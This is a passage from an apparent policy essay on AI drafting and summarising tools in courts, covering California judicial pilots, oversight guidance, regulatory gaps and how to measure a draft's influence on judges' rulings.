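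Most of these safeguards are designed for advice that a judge can identify and reject, but newer tools write text instead. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that two of California's largest courts are testing an AI tool that drafts orders and prepares research memos. The Los Angeles court began its pilot in February 2026. Judges have mainly used the tool in civil cases, but documents obtained by the news organisation CalMatters suggest it may be extended to criminal cases. People will not know whether the tool is reviewing their case.

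The safeguard depends largely on judges checking AI material themselves. Guidance that California's court system adopted in 2025 advises judges to take reasonable steps to verify such material and to consider whether to disclose its use. Checking may catch an invented citation, but it is less likely to catch a relevant fact that a summary left out, because the judge would have to read the file to notice, and the summary is meant to save her that time. If she stops reading files, she also loses the independent information that seems to make overrides worthwhile.

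The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework in March 2026 to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, applies it to three hypothetical cases, covering police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and the classification of prisoners. The framework asks agencies to consider a tool's purpose, the people it affects and their own capacity for oversight. This is close to what Green wants, but it is only guidance, so it depends on agencies judging their own capacity honestly and being willing to reject tools they would like to have.

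Some police departments use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera audio, and a bail judge relies on the police account to check the risk score. If software produced both, the judge could mistake an error in the report for independent confirmation of a high score.

The legal rules may cover tools that draft rulings but not tools that summarize evidence. The EU would probably treat a system that drafts rulings as high-risk, but a company might argue that a summary is only preparatory work, which can be exempt. Virginia's statute covers tools that produce "recommendations or predictions". A draft order granting a motion is in effect a recommendation, but a summary of the evidence may not be.

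Override rates don't show how much a draft influences a judge either, because a judge who edits a draft has neither accepted nor rejected it. A court could save each draft and compare it with the signed order, but close similarity might only mean that the judge would have written much the same thing without it. To measure the draft's effect on rulings, the court would have to withhold it in randomly chosen cases and compare the results, as Dane County did with its printout. The California pilots would be a good opportunity to do this before judges use the tool in criminal cases.
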